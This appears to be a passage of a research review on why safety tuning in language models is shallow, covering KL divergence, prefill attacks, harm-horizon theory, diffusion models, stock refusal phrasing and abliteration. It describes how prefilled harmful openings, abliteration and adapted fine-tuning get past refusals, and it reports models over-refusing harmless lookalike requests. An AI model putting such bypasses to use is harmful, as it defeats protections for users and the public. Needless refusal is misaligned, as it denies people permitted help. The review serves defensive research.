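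Low divergence at a late position can also result from a small change that targets dangerous tokens. Suppose the base model gives a dangerous token a probability of 5% and the tuned model never writes it, sharing that 5% among the other tokens in proportion. The divergence is only −log₂(0.95), or 0.07 bits, which would barely show on a graph that begins at several bits. Over many positions, such changes could prevent much harm. The results with displaced openings suggest that this is unlikely to fully explain Llama 2's behavior, but that evidence comes from testing the behavior directly rather than from measuring divergence.

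The tuned Llama may still have had some control after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. At that point, 43% of its continuations were not rated fully harmful, and doubling the supplied text from 20 tokens to 40 had raised the share rated fully harmful by less than one percentage point. The continuations not rated fully harmful may include refusals, partly harmful answers rated 3 or 4, and text that wandered off the subject. The base model had no safety tuning, yet 31% of its answers were also not rated fully harmful. To estimate fairly how much tuning still contributes after 40 tokens, we would need the base model's rate after the same 40 tokens.

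Tests on newer models found less resistance. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started the answers of models from several companies with longer harmful text. On one set of requests, 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. After 500 tokens, the tuned Gemma 2 9B refused no more than 1.3% of requests in any of four test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted better, but its refusal rate was still under 25% after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed answers that declined in unusual words or became vague. Their refusal rates therefore can't be converted into harm rates like Qi and colleagues', and the newer models are not necessarily worse than Llama 2.

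Zhang and colleagues also found that a harmful opening does not erase the tendency to refuse. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. But the inserted marker also recreates the start of an answer, where tuning has its greatest effect. The result is therefore encouraging about the model's ability to recognize harm, but it also confirms that the model acts on this recognition mainly at that point.

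### The base model as a yardstick

A tuned model's agreement with its base model suggests danger only if the base model is dangerous. The base models that Qi and colleagues used were dangerous, since they gave fully harmful answers to 69% and 85% of requests. But *SafeEvo* (2026) measured refusal rates of 15% to 48% in the base models it tested, although *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) treats base models as not refusing harmful requests. A tuned model that matched one of the *SafeEvo* base models late in an answer might have inherited a tendency to refuse.

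Developers can strengthen such tendencies deliberately. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, this cut the attack success rate on one test from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant of the method cut it to 1.0%. If a developer then tuned this model for safety, its late divergence could be low simply because little remained to change.

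High divergence can also mislead, because it shows that tuning changed the probabilities but not whether the change made the model safer. For example, *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a conversation before answering. The safety-trained version diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and remained divergent throughout. But a comparison version without the safety training did the same, because both versions had learned to postpone the answer, while the base model began answering at once. The divergence mostly reflected this change of format.

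Comparing the two trained versions with each other was more informative. Their divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision, and faded afterward. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of safety training should therefore compare two models with the same general training whenever they can. Qi and colleagues could not do so with Llama 2 and Gemma, because the tuned versions had been trained to follow instructions as well as to refuse.

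Mismatched models create a similar problem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a declining pattern in the Llama 3 family that agrees with the earlier KL results. However, it compared base Llama 3.1 with tuned Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change in model version. Many of the affected tokens were also harmless and concerned style or structure.

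*ShallowDefend* and *SAVeR²* show that safety training can affect more than the opening of an answer. In *SAVeR²*, models trained to reason about safety differed greatly from the base model throughout their answers on safety data, but only slightly on general data. A change of style alone is a less likely explanation, since it would probably have appeared on both.

### The branching factor

Tuning also narrows the range of things a model might write next. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens that a model chooses among at each step:

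B = exp(H ÷ N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt, calculated with natural logarithms, and N is their length in tokens. B is similar to the effective number of fillers in a phrase frame, but it covers every position in the answer instead of a single slot. B would be 12 if 12 tokens were equally likely at every step, and about 1.2 if every step had one token with a probability of 95.5% and another with 4.5%.

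These figures match the largest differences that Yang and colleagues found. At the start of an answer, tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Over whole answers, it typically reduced it by a factor of two to five. But the gap depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions at a lower temperature, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 before tuning and 1.28 after.

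Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization both reduced the branching factor in OLMo 2. The reductions were 42% and 21%, respectively, in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 15% and 26% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

The branching factor usually fell as an answer went on, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, which gives the model no topic to follow. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again, in both base and tuned models. The decline therefore seems to come largely from the model conditioning on its own growing text, and tuning seems to set how low the values are and how steeply they fall at the start.

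This offers another explanation for part of the KL curve. Two models that are both nearly certain of the same next token can't diverge much, so divergence should tend to fall along an answer after almost any kind of tuning. Lin and colleagues saw this fall on general requests, where refusal was rarely relevant. To show that safety tuning specifically is shallow, researchers would have to compare the curve for harmful answers with one for equally predictable harmless answers. A model's behavior after a displaced opening is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve.

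Yang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one in which Qi and colleagues supplied refusals to base models. They let the Llama-3-70B base model write most of an answer, but a small tuned model chose the next word wherever the base model was uncertain. The tuned model intervened mostly early in the answer, and its choices reduced the base model's branching factor. Yang and colleagues infer that tuning steers a model onto narrow paths that pretraining had already created. If so, a refusal is one of these paths, and a model enters it by writing "I cannot".

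A low branching factor is the closest measurement so far of a formulaic sequence in a model, because it means each next token is nearly certain. But it describes the answers to only one prompt at a time. A model could tailor its refusal to each request and repeat that refusal almost word for word whenever it received the same request. Its branching factor would then be close to 1, even though its refusals varied widely between requests. Most of Yang and colleagues' tasks were also ordinary, such as writing stories and news, so their figures don't show how predictable refusals are.

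### Prefilling in current models

Prefilling, or supplying the start of a model's answer, remains an effective attack on recent models whose weights are public. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests of 50 such models from six providers. All were vulnerable, though some reasoning models were less so. People who run these models on their own computers control the software, so the developer can't block prefilling and has to rely on the model's training to resist it.

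A company that keeps its weights private can change the interface instead, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic used to encourage developers to write the first words of an answer. Its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends this for skipping preambles, enforcing a format and keeping a role-play character consistent. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models, along with Claude Mythos Preview, now return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. The page lists this rule among ordinary validation errors, not as a safety measure, and directs developers to other ways of controlling format. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a narrow exception. After one model refuses, a developer may pass the text that model had already written to an approved fallback model.

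Blocking prefilled answers protects against misuse through that interface, but it doesn't change how the model responds to a harmful opening, which could still come from an unlucky sample or an unusual request. Qi and colleagues addressed that behavior by training Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings. The block also keeps independent researchers from testing newer Claude models the way Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4. Unless companies give researchers special access or publish such tests themselves, most evidence about what models do when their usual opening is replaced will come from open-weight models.

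## Why training concentrates on the opening words

Two 2026 papers derive mathematically why ordinary safety training would mostly affect the first few tokens of a model's answers, where Qi and colleagues measured the largest differences between tuned and base models. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that training does not push the model to change the tokens that come after an answer's harmfulness is settled. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal once it has begun, so it learns little from the later tokens. Young's argument applies to reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers, and the second paper's applies to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which learn from example answers.

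### Harm information and the harm horizon

Young starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which training minimizes

λ × (expected harm) + KL(tuned ‖ base)

Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for a finished answer, and λ sets the weight of that score relative to the penalty for departing from the base model.

Let hₜ be the expected harm once the model has written t tokens, averaged over every way it might finish. Each new token changes this expectation by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The changes average to zero over the possible next tokens, because hₜ₋₁ is already an average over those tokens. This property makes the sequence hₜ a martingale. A good weather forecast has the same property, since a forecaster who expects to raise the forecast tomorrow should raise it today.

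It follows that the changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of the final harm score is a simple sum over the n tokens of the answer:

Var(harm) = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ, where Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]

Young calls Iₜ the harm information of position t. It measures how much the token at that position reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

The gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters, also splits by position. Position t contributes the average of

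Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y<t))

This is the covariance between the expected harm after a token and the parameter change that would make the token more likely. If some candidate tokens lead to more harm than others, training shifts probability toward the safer ones. If all lead to the same expected harm, hₜ is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the position contributes nothing. Young also proves that the size of the contribution is at most proportional to √Iₜ, so a position with little harm information has a weak influence on training.

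Suppose that the harm of an answer depends only on its first k tokens. The smallest such k is the harm horizon. At positions after the horizon, harm information and the gradient from harm are both zero, and more data or longer training would not change this.

### A two-token example

In an invented example, an answer has two tokens. The first token determines whether the answer complies or refuses, and refusals are never harmful. The table gives the harm information of each token in three cases.

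| Case | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with probability 0.4, and compliance is always harmful | 0.24 | 0 |
| Complies with probability 0.4, and half of those answers turn harmful | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Complies with probability 0.01, and half of those answers turn harmful | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

In the first case, expected harm starts at 0.4 and jumps to 1 or 0 with the first token. The average squared change is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The second token can't change the expected harm, so the harm horizon is one token.

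In the second case, expected harm starts at 0.2 and the first token moves it to 0.5 or 0, so the first token's harm information is 0.06. After a compliant start, the second token moves expected harm from 0.5 to 1 or 0, a squared change of 0.25. Compliant starts occur in 40% of answers, so the second token's harm information is 0.10. The second token therefore provides more training signal than the first.

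The third case is the same model after training has made compliance rare. A compliant start still turns harmful half the time, but the model now writes one in only 1% of answers, and the second token's harm information has fallen to 0.0025. By making compliant openings rare, training has left itself little signal for changing the second token. The opening's harm information has fallen too, but only after training had already changed the opening.

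When the model rarely writes compliant starts, it learns more slowly to avoid harm after them, but it can still learn. The KL penalty is also weighted by how often the model writes such starts, so it weakens in the same proportion as the training signal for safety. Young's formula for positions within the horizon implies that, with λ = 3, training to completion would cut the chance of harm after a compliant start from 0.5 to about 0.05, however rare such starts were. Real training stops earlier and uses a limited number of samples. If compliant starts make up 1% of answers, a batch of 50 answers will contain none about 60% of the time. Shallow tuning is therefore the best solution only in the first case, and in the third it results from incomplete training.

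### Autoregressive consistency

In supervised fine-tuning, each token of the example refusal is a separate training target, so the harm horizon doesn't apply. Training raises the model's raw score for a target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so less likely tokens get a larger increase. This factor is 0.94 for a token with a probability of 0.06, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

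*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* builds its argument on this. It defines a base model as having autoregressive consistency on a set of answers if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. The proof then has three steps:

1. Where the next token is nearly certain, a change in the parameters can barely move its probability. The gradient at those positions is at most proportional to √ε.
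2. The first training update therefore changes mainly the early positions, and the later ones remain nearly as predictable as before.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next update. If the learning rate is small enough, the tuned model ends training close to the base model at every late position.

Direct preference optimization gives a similar result, because its gradient is a weighted difference between the token-by-token gradients of the preferred and rejected answers. If both answers become predictable after a few tokens, the gradients from the later tokens shrink in both.

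To check the assumption, the paper measured next-token probabilities in the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models. The test data was 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening and then leveled off at about 0.5. The paper acknowledges that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, but points out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well.

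The gap between 0.5 and near-certainty makes the bound on the gradient uninformative, because every model satisfies the bound at ε = 0.5. The average push on a late token would still be 0.5, about half the largest possible push, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. The theorem by itself therefore can't explain shallow alignment in these two models.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, namely that the later tokens mostly teach the model how its developers phrase refusals. After "I cannot", a base model may split its probability between "help" and "assist" but give very little to any continuation that ends up complying. When Qi and colleagues supplied base models with refusal openings, the models seldom went on to comply, which supports this view.

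### The recovery penalty

Young's remedy is to give later positions a training signal of their own. Training would present the model with the beginnings of harmful answers and, at each position t, add a penalty of

μ × γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − probability of a recovery token)

Recovery tokens are ones such as "Sorry" that suggest the model is turning back. The strength of the penalty is μ, and γ, which is at most 1, can make it fade along the answer. Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form. If the base model writes a recovery token with probability p₀, the trained model's probability p satisfies

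log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = log[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] + μγᵗ⁻¹

The penalty thus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If p₀ is 0.01 (odds of 1 to 99), a penalty of 3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, and raises the probability to about 0.17. Reaching 0.5 would take a penalty of 4.6, or 13.8 if the base model's chance of recovery were one in a million.

If the model has an independent 17% chance of recovering at each token, it would recover at least once in ten tokens 84% of the time, compared with 10% for the base model. But each of those positions adds about half a bit of KL divergence, which could reduce the model's other abilities. A fading penalty adds less divergence but also gives less protection. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 3 shrinks to 0.24 by the 50th token, where the chance of recovery is only 1.3%.

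A model could also reduce the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then continuing the harmful answer, because the penalty depends on particular words regardless of what follows them. The apology would then be a stock phrase with no control over behavior. Young acknowledges the underlying problem that the theory describes tokens, while harm depends on meaning.

### Testing the assumptions

The recovery penalty is in tension with the idea of a harm horizon, which holds that the first few tokens settle how harmful an answer will be. Training a model to recover later in an answer is useful only if later tokens can still change how harmful it is. If they can, ordinary training also has some signal at those positions.

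The evidence suggests that an answer's opening seldom fully determines whether the answer is harmful. Even when Qi and colleagues started Llama 2's answers with 40 harmful tokens, many of the answers were not fully harmful. The opening might still determine the outcome for each individual request, but nobody seems to have checked. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that some answers begin by refusing and then comply. The third case in the two-token example therefore describes real models better than the first. Later positions matter, but only after openings that a tuned model rarely writes.

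The length of the horizon also depends on how developers score harm. Young assumes a fixed score for the finished answer. A few words may be enough to determine the score if it depends only on whether the model complied. But if answers with more usable detail score worse, every additional detail carries harm information.

Young predicts that the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² × Iₜ. This needs stronger assumptions than the zero-gradient theorem, namely that λ is small and that each position has its own parameters. Neither holds in practice, because tuning changes refusal openings drastically and these models are transformers, which use the same parameters at every position. The prediction also concerns answers that the tuned model writes itself, which Qi and colleagues' curve does not cover.

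An appendix to Young's paper allows for shared parameters, which let changes meant for the opening also affect later positions. It predicts instead that the tuned model will differ from the base model there too, but in ways unrelated to harm. The tuned model's chance of recovering from a harmful start should stay close to the base model's. If so, high divergence late in an answer, such as *SAVeR$^2$* reports for its reasoning models, would not be enough to establish deep alignment.

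*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports data relevant to this prediction. In Llama 3.1 8B, KL divergence between the tuned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. The researchers also supplied four tokens of a harmful answer and then exaggerated the remaining differences between the models as the answer continued. This cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, which suggests that those differences were relevant to safety, since exaggerating differences unrelated to harm shouldn't have helped. But four tokens may not reach past the horizon, and exaggeration this strong might have garbled some answers. The paper tested general ability mostly with multiple-choice questions, which wouldn't reveal garbled text.

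The same paper offers a rival explanation in which token position itself causes shallow alignment. It argues that gradients weaken at later tokens because these tokens depend on longer contexts, while early tokens receive extra signal because every later prediction depends on them. The point about longer contexts is doubtful for a transformer, because each position can draw directly on every earlier one through the same number of layers.

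The paper's main evidence is a count of "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the tuned model does. After harmful requests, there were about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 after harmless requests. The count measures how much training changed the model's predictions, since there would be no such tokens if training had changed nothing. Its decline therefore adds little to what the KL curve already showed. The paper instead interprets these tokens as signs that safety training is unfinished.

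*ShallowDefend* better separates the effect of a token's position from the effect of the information it carries about harm, because its models write an assessment and a label, "comply" or "refuse", before they reply. One version of its reward checks only that the label is right and that some reply follows, which puts the horizon at the label by design. The effect of training peaked near the label, whereas it should have been largest at the first token if distance from the start weakened learning. Young's theorem also implies that training on the reply should add almost nothing. A model trained only on the tokens up to the label stayed robust, although it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Young's theorem therefore seems to work where its central assumption holds, but these results can't show that ordinary rewards have such a short horizon.

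### Diffusion language models

In most language models, the first token the model chooses is also the first in the answer, so it is hard to tell whether safety training concentrates on early decisions or on opening words. Diffusion language models separate the two because they can, in principle, fill in the answer in any order. They start with every position masked, predict a token for each position at once, and fill in a few at each step.

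In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared tuned and base versions of the diffusion language model LLaDA on harmful answers to 150 requests. They filled in the answers from left to right, in order of the model's confidence, and at random. In all three orders, the KL divergence between the two versions was high in the earliest steps and fell quickly, which suggests that how early a word is chosen matters more than whether it opens the answer. However, as in models that write from left to right, part of the fall could come from the text becoming more predictable as the answer fills in.

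*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Before LLaDA and a similar model, Dream, began to fill in a 128-token answer, the researchers fixed a stock refusal or a stock compliant phrase at one position in it. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that were unsafe, by the phrase's position.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | Start | One-eighth | Quarter | Half | Three-quarters |
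|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA tuned, compliance | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream tuned, compliance | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A phrase present from the first step affects LLaDA wherever it appears in the answer, so early decisions matter apart from word order. But the effect is always strongest at the start of the answer, and in the tuned Dream model it nearly disappears by the middle. The judge was Llama Guard 3 8B. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding a refusal to an answer seldom caused it to misclassify the answer, so such errors probably explain little of the drop in the base models.

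In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about position. When they tested LLaDA on 100 harmful questions, phrases placed later in the answer did more damage than phrases at the start. But they used affirmative phrases at the start and procedural ones later, so the wording may have caused the difference. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase at every position, which makes their comparison more reliable.

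LLaDA can fill in tokens in any order, but Xie and colleagues also found that it mostly writes from left to right. When it filled in 128 tokens over 32 steps, the average position of the new tokens moved almost steadily rightward, for both harmless and harmful requests. This weakens another of Wang and colleagues' findings, that "sorry" and "can't" appear as leading candidates mostly in the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. Because the model writes roughly from left to right, its early steps mostly fill early positions.

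With diffusion models, researchers can also detect potential refusals that don't appear in the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that refusal-related tokens became the top candidate at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but appeared in the final text of only 4% and 2%. In LLaDA, the signal lasted about 7 consecutive steps before unsafe answers and 21 before safe ones. Unsafe answers may therefore result from a tendency to refuse that fades too soon. But the list of refusal-related tokens for Dream includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information", and the harmless prompts used to filter the list were programming problems, so harmless requests with alarming vocabulary might produce the same signal.

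Both 2026 derivations imply that training can change a model's behavior at later positions if it provides a learning signal there. Jeung and colleagues found evidence for this in LLaDA. Further training on ordinary refusals cut the attack success rate for direct requests from 14.6% to 5.0%, but when the start of a harmful answer was supplied, the rate fell only from 69.6% to 65.8%. When they instead trained the original model to write an end-of-text token at any masked position in a harmful answer, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.9%.

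### Why a stock phrase is cheap to learn

Autoregressive consistency, the tendency to continue a text as it began, helps explain why models learn stock refusals so easily. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a standard apology a probability of 0.05 and each of the next seven a probability of 0.9. The supervised fine-tuning loss for a token is −log₂ p, so the first token contributes 4.3 bits, about 80% of the total, and the other seven together contribute 1.1. If the next seven tokens were less predictable, with a probability of 0.3 each, they would contribute 12.2 bits and the first token's share would fall to 26%. Reasons specific to the request should therefore spread learning further along the answer, although some of that learning would concern wording rather than the judgment of harm.

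Young's theory explains shallow alignment but not why tuned models repeat the same refusal. At the exact optimum of the objective, two equally harmless refusals keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. If the base model would refuse in a hundred ways, the tuned model should use the same hundred, only more often. A single dominant phrase must come from something the theory leaves out, such as example answers with uniform wording, a reward model that scores one wording higher, or training that stops short of the optimum.

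The two derivations also don't explain what triggers the opening words. Young analyzes one fixed request at a time, and autoregressive consistency applies only after an answer has begun.

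## Training on the set phrase compared with training on reasons

Kim and Kim studied what a model learns from a stock phrase by training copies of the same base models on the same harmful requests and changing only the wording of the refusals. If the copies then differ in what they refuse, the wording is the likely cause.

The main experiments fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. A larger Llama model first rewrote each refusal as one short refusal statement followed by a rationale of at least two sentences. It then produced variants, for example by deleting the statement or moving it to the end.

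Kim and Kim tested the resulting models on harmful requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and on 550 harmless requests from XSTest and OKTest that resemble harmful ones. One example is "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A judge model classified each answer as complying or refusing. For harmless requests, it counted evasive answers as refusals, and its labels agreed well with human labels (κ = 0.81).

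### Removing, moving and rewording the statement

Llama answered 39% of the harmless XSTest requests when its training refusals contained both the set phrase and the rationale, and 71% when they contained only the rationale. With the set phrase removed, its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct.

The table combines XSTest and OKTest, and shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model answered.

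| Refusals in the training data | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 46 | 55 | 54 | 42 |
| Statement, then rationale | 40 | 52 | 48 | 47 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55 | 63 | 48 | 55 |
| Rationale, then statement | 56 | 60 | 55 | 63 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 45 | 52 | 55 | 65 |
| Rationale only, in generic terms | 63 | 75 | 58 | 67 |
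| Rationale only | 65 | 76 | 68 | 71 |
| Rationale only, naming the request | 75 | 84 | 73 | 76 |

Deleting the statement raised scores by 20 to 25 points in every model. Moving it to the end raised them by 7 to 16 points, which fits the idea that the opening has a special role in training. When every refusal begins with nearly the same words, the model can learn a single choice between apologizing and answering, whereas a refusal that gives the rationale first begins with words about the particular request. But putting the statement at the end did worse than deleting it, so position explains only part of the effect.

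Rationales that named the requested act scored 9 to 15 points higher than those that referred only to "this kind of behavior", but even the generic rationales did better than every version with a refusal statement.

The most surprising result is that a fixed opening can cause false refusals even when it contains no refusal and has nothing to do with safety. Training on "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance with harmless requests as much as training on the apology did in Mistral, and about 80% as much in Llama, 65% in Gemma and 25% in Qwen. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained on this opening thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

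Kim and Kim added the prefix only to the safety data, so it marked an answer as a refusal as reliably as an apology would. The result therefore doesn't quite show that fixed phrases are harmful in themselves. It would be useful to test adding the prefix to the 1,024 helpful answers too. If false refusals then disappeared, the problem would be a fixed phrase that occurs only in refusals, not fixed phrases in general.

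Varying the apology helped less than removing it. Using fifteen phrasings in different styles raised scores by 8 to 15 points in three models but did not improve Gemma's. Compliance with harmful AdvBench requests also rose from 1% to 10% in Mistral and from 1% to 6% in Gemma, so paraphrasing the apology is not a safe substitute for better reasons.

### Attaching the phrase to one word

Another experiment tested whether the statement becomes linked to particular words. Kim and Kim chose five words common in harmful requests ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot") and trained five versions of each model, one for each word. In each version, refusals began with the refusal statement only if the request contained the chosen word (about 51 of the 256). The other refusals contained only a rationale. They then tested every version on 50 harmless requests for each word.

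Compliance fell most for the chosen word. For example, Llama answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot" when the statement had accompanied that word, compared with 88% to 90% in the other four versions. For all four models and all five words, compliance with requests containing the chosen word was lower than the average for the other versions, by about 11 points overall. All the training requests were harmful, whichever word they contained, so the refusal statement must have caused the difference.

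This is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can learn to link a stock phrase to a surface cue. However, the effect extended beyond the chosen word. Llama answered 60% of harmless "money" requests after training on rationales alone, but only 42% in each version that paired the phrase with a different word. Gemma showed a similar drop. So the phrase seems to make a model more cautious in general as well as more sensitive to one word.

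### First-token entropy and attribution

Kim and Kim also measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model is nearly certain how to begin. On harmful requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training with both parts and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to 1.04 and 3.0 equally likely first tokens.

The low figure shows that the apology had become formulaic inside the model, not just frequent in its output. This is expected after training on refusals that all begin alike, so the results on harmless lookalikes are more informative. On these, the model trained with both parts had an entropy of 0.25, well below its 0.62 on ordinary instructions, so alarming vocabulary made its opening more predictable even when the request was harmless. The model trained on rationales alone had an entropy of 0.84 on the lookalikes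 and 0.76 on ordinary instructions.

Kim and Kim blanked out one token of the request at a time and recalculated the entropy to see which words produced this certainty. They sorted the results for 79 XSTest requests by hand. In the model trained with both parts, the most influential words were alarming ones in 48 requests, uninformative ones in 24, and words that carried the meaning of the request in 7. In the model trained on rationales alone, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of the 79. OKTest gave similar results.

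These figures probably overstate the contrast. The categories depend on human judgment, and an alarming word can also carry meaning, as "kill" does in the question about Python. The method also measures how certain the model is about its first token, not whether it refuses. The keyword experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the training data and measured what the model then refused.

### Whether the statement makes a model safer

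A model that answers more harmless requests may just be more willing to answer everything. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are poor tests of this, because nearly all the trained models refused nearly everything in them. Kim and Kim therefore also used four harder benchmarks, some of which disguise harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with.

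| Refusals in the training data | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 25 | 27 | 16 | 15 |
| Statement, then rationale | 21 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Rationale only | 20 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

Training on rationales seems to have improved the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a general willingness to answer should also have raised the figures in the last row, which didn't rise. The first row suggests that rationales can also contribute to safety, since the models trained on bare statements did worst in three of the four families. However, none of the versions was robust. Even after training on rationales alone, Llama complied with 25% of requests in HarmBench, one of the four benchmarks.

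MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, so Llama's increase in compliance from 2% to 6% represents four answers. Across the four main models, compliance was 7 out of 400 with both parts and 18 out of 400 with rationales alone. When GPT-5.1 judged the answers instead, the figures were 2 and 4. Most of the increase therefore depends on the judge, but it may not be entirely an artifact. In two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, compliance was 5 points higher with rationales alone, while in two models of about 70 billion parameters the difference was at most one point.

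### How far the result generalizes

Rationales also had an advantage in larger models and with more than 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-70B answered 52% of the harmless requests after training with both parts and 71% after training on rationales alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 49% and 76%. When Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless requests answered by the Llama model trained on bare statements fell from 46% to 18%. The share answered by the one trained on rationales alone stayed at about 66%.

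Length doesn't explain the advantage of training on rationales. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, and models trained on these shorter rationales answered 66% to 74% of harmless requests. A stock phrase in the prompt can also make a model overcautious without any training. When a prompt to the Llama base model included five example exchanges, three of them refusals, the model answered 59% of harmless requests if the refusals contained both a refusal statement and a rationale, and 83% if they contained only a rationale.

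All the safety examples came from one public data set, and the same Llama model edited them. The larger limitation is that every request in the safety data was harmful, so nothing in it taught the models that a harmless request can contain alarming words. A fixed refusal statement may therefore do more damage here than in a commercial training program, where developers can add harmless requests with the same alarming words or vary the sentence structure of harmful ones.

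Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B supports this interpretation. Its refusals were among the most repetitive that Li and colleagues counted. Yet in Kim and Kim's tests it answered 83% of the harmless requests, more than any of their own Llama-3.1-8B versions in the table above, and complied with only 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 4% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Its training differed in many undisclosed ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a model can keep a stock refusal and still answer most harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

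### Longer refusals and tampering

Fixed wording may also make refusals easier to remove. People with access to a model's weights can edit them to suppress an internal direction associated with refusing, a technique known as abliteration. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that brief, uniform refusals concentrate the tendency to refuse in one place, which makes it easy to suppress.

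To make refusal depend less on a single direction in a model's activations, researchers fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary examples. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined, and then explained why the request was unethical. After abliteration, which removes that direction, the original models refused only 14% to 21% of harmful test requests, while the models trained on longer refusals still refused 91% to 97%.

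The edit also did more damage to the models trained to give longer refusals. On a test of general knowledge, the score of the Llama 2 version with longer refusals fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its answers were no longer coherent. The original version's score fell from 47.5% to 46.8%. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusing had become more entangled with the model's other abilities.

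The experiment can't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because it compared the new models with the released versions and not with models trained on the same 4,289 requests and short refusals. The extra safety training might have helped regardless of the wording. The judge also classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so a damaged model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped could count as having refused.

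*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) similarly found that models resisted abliteration best when their pretraining combined several safety signals, including rewritten text, refusals and labels. Models that relied on a narrow style of refusal were vulnerable. But resistance to one kind of edit may not extend to others. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which lists longer refusals among existing defenses, reports that further fine-tuning adapted to the defense can defeat tamper-resistant models as a class while preserving their abilities.

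### Deliberative alignment and safe completions

Commercial developers have moved toward training on reasons too, although they have usually changed more than the wording of refusals. OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

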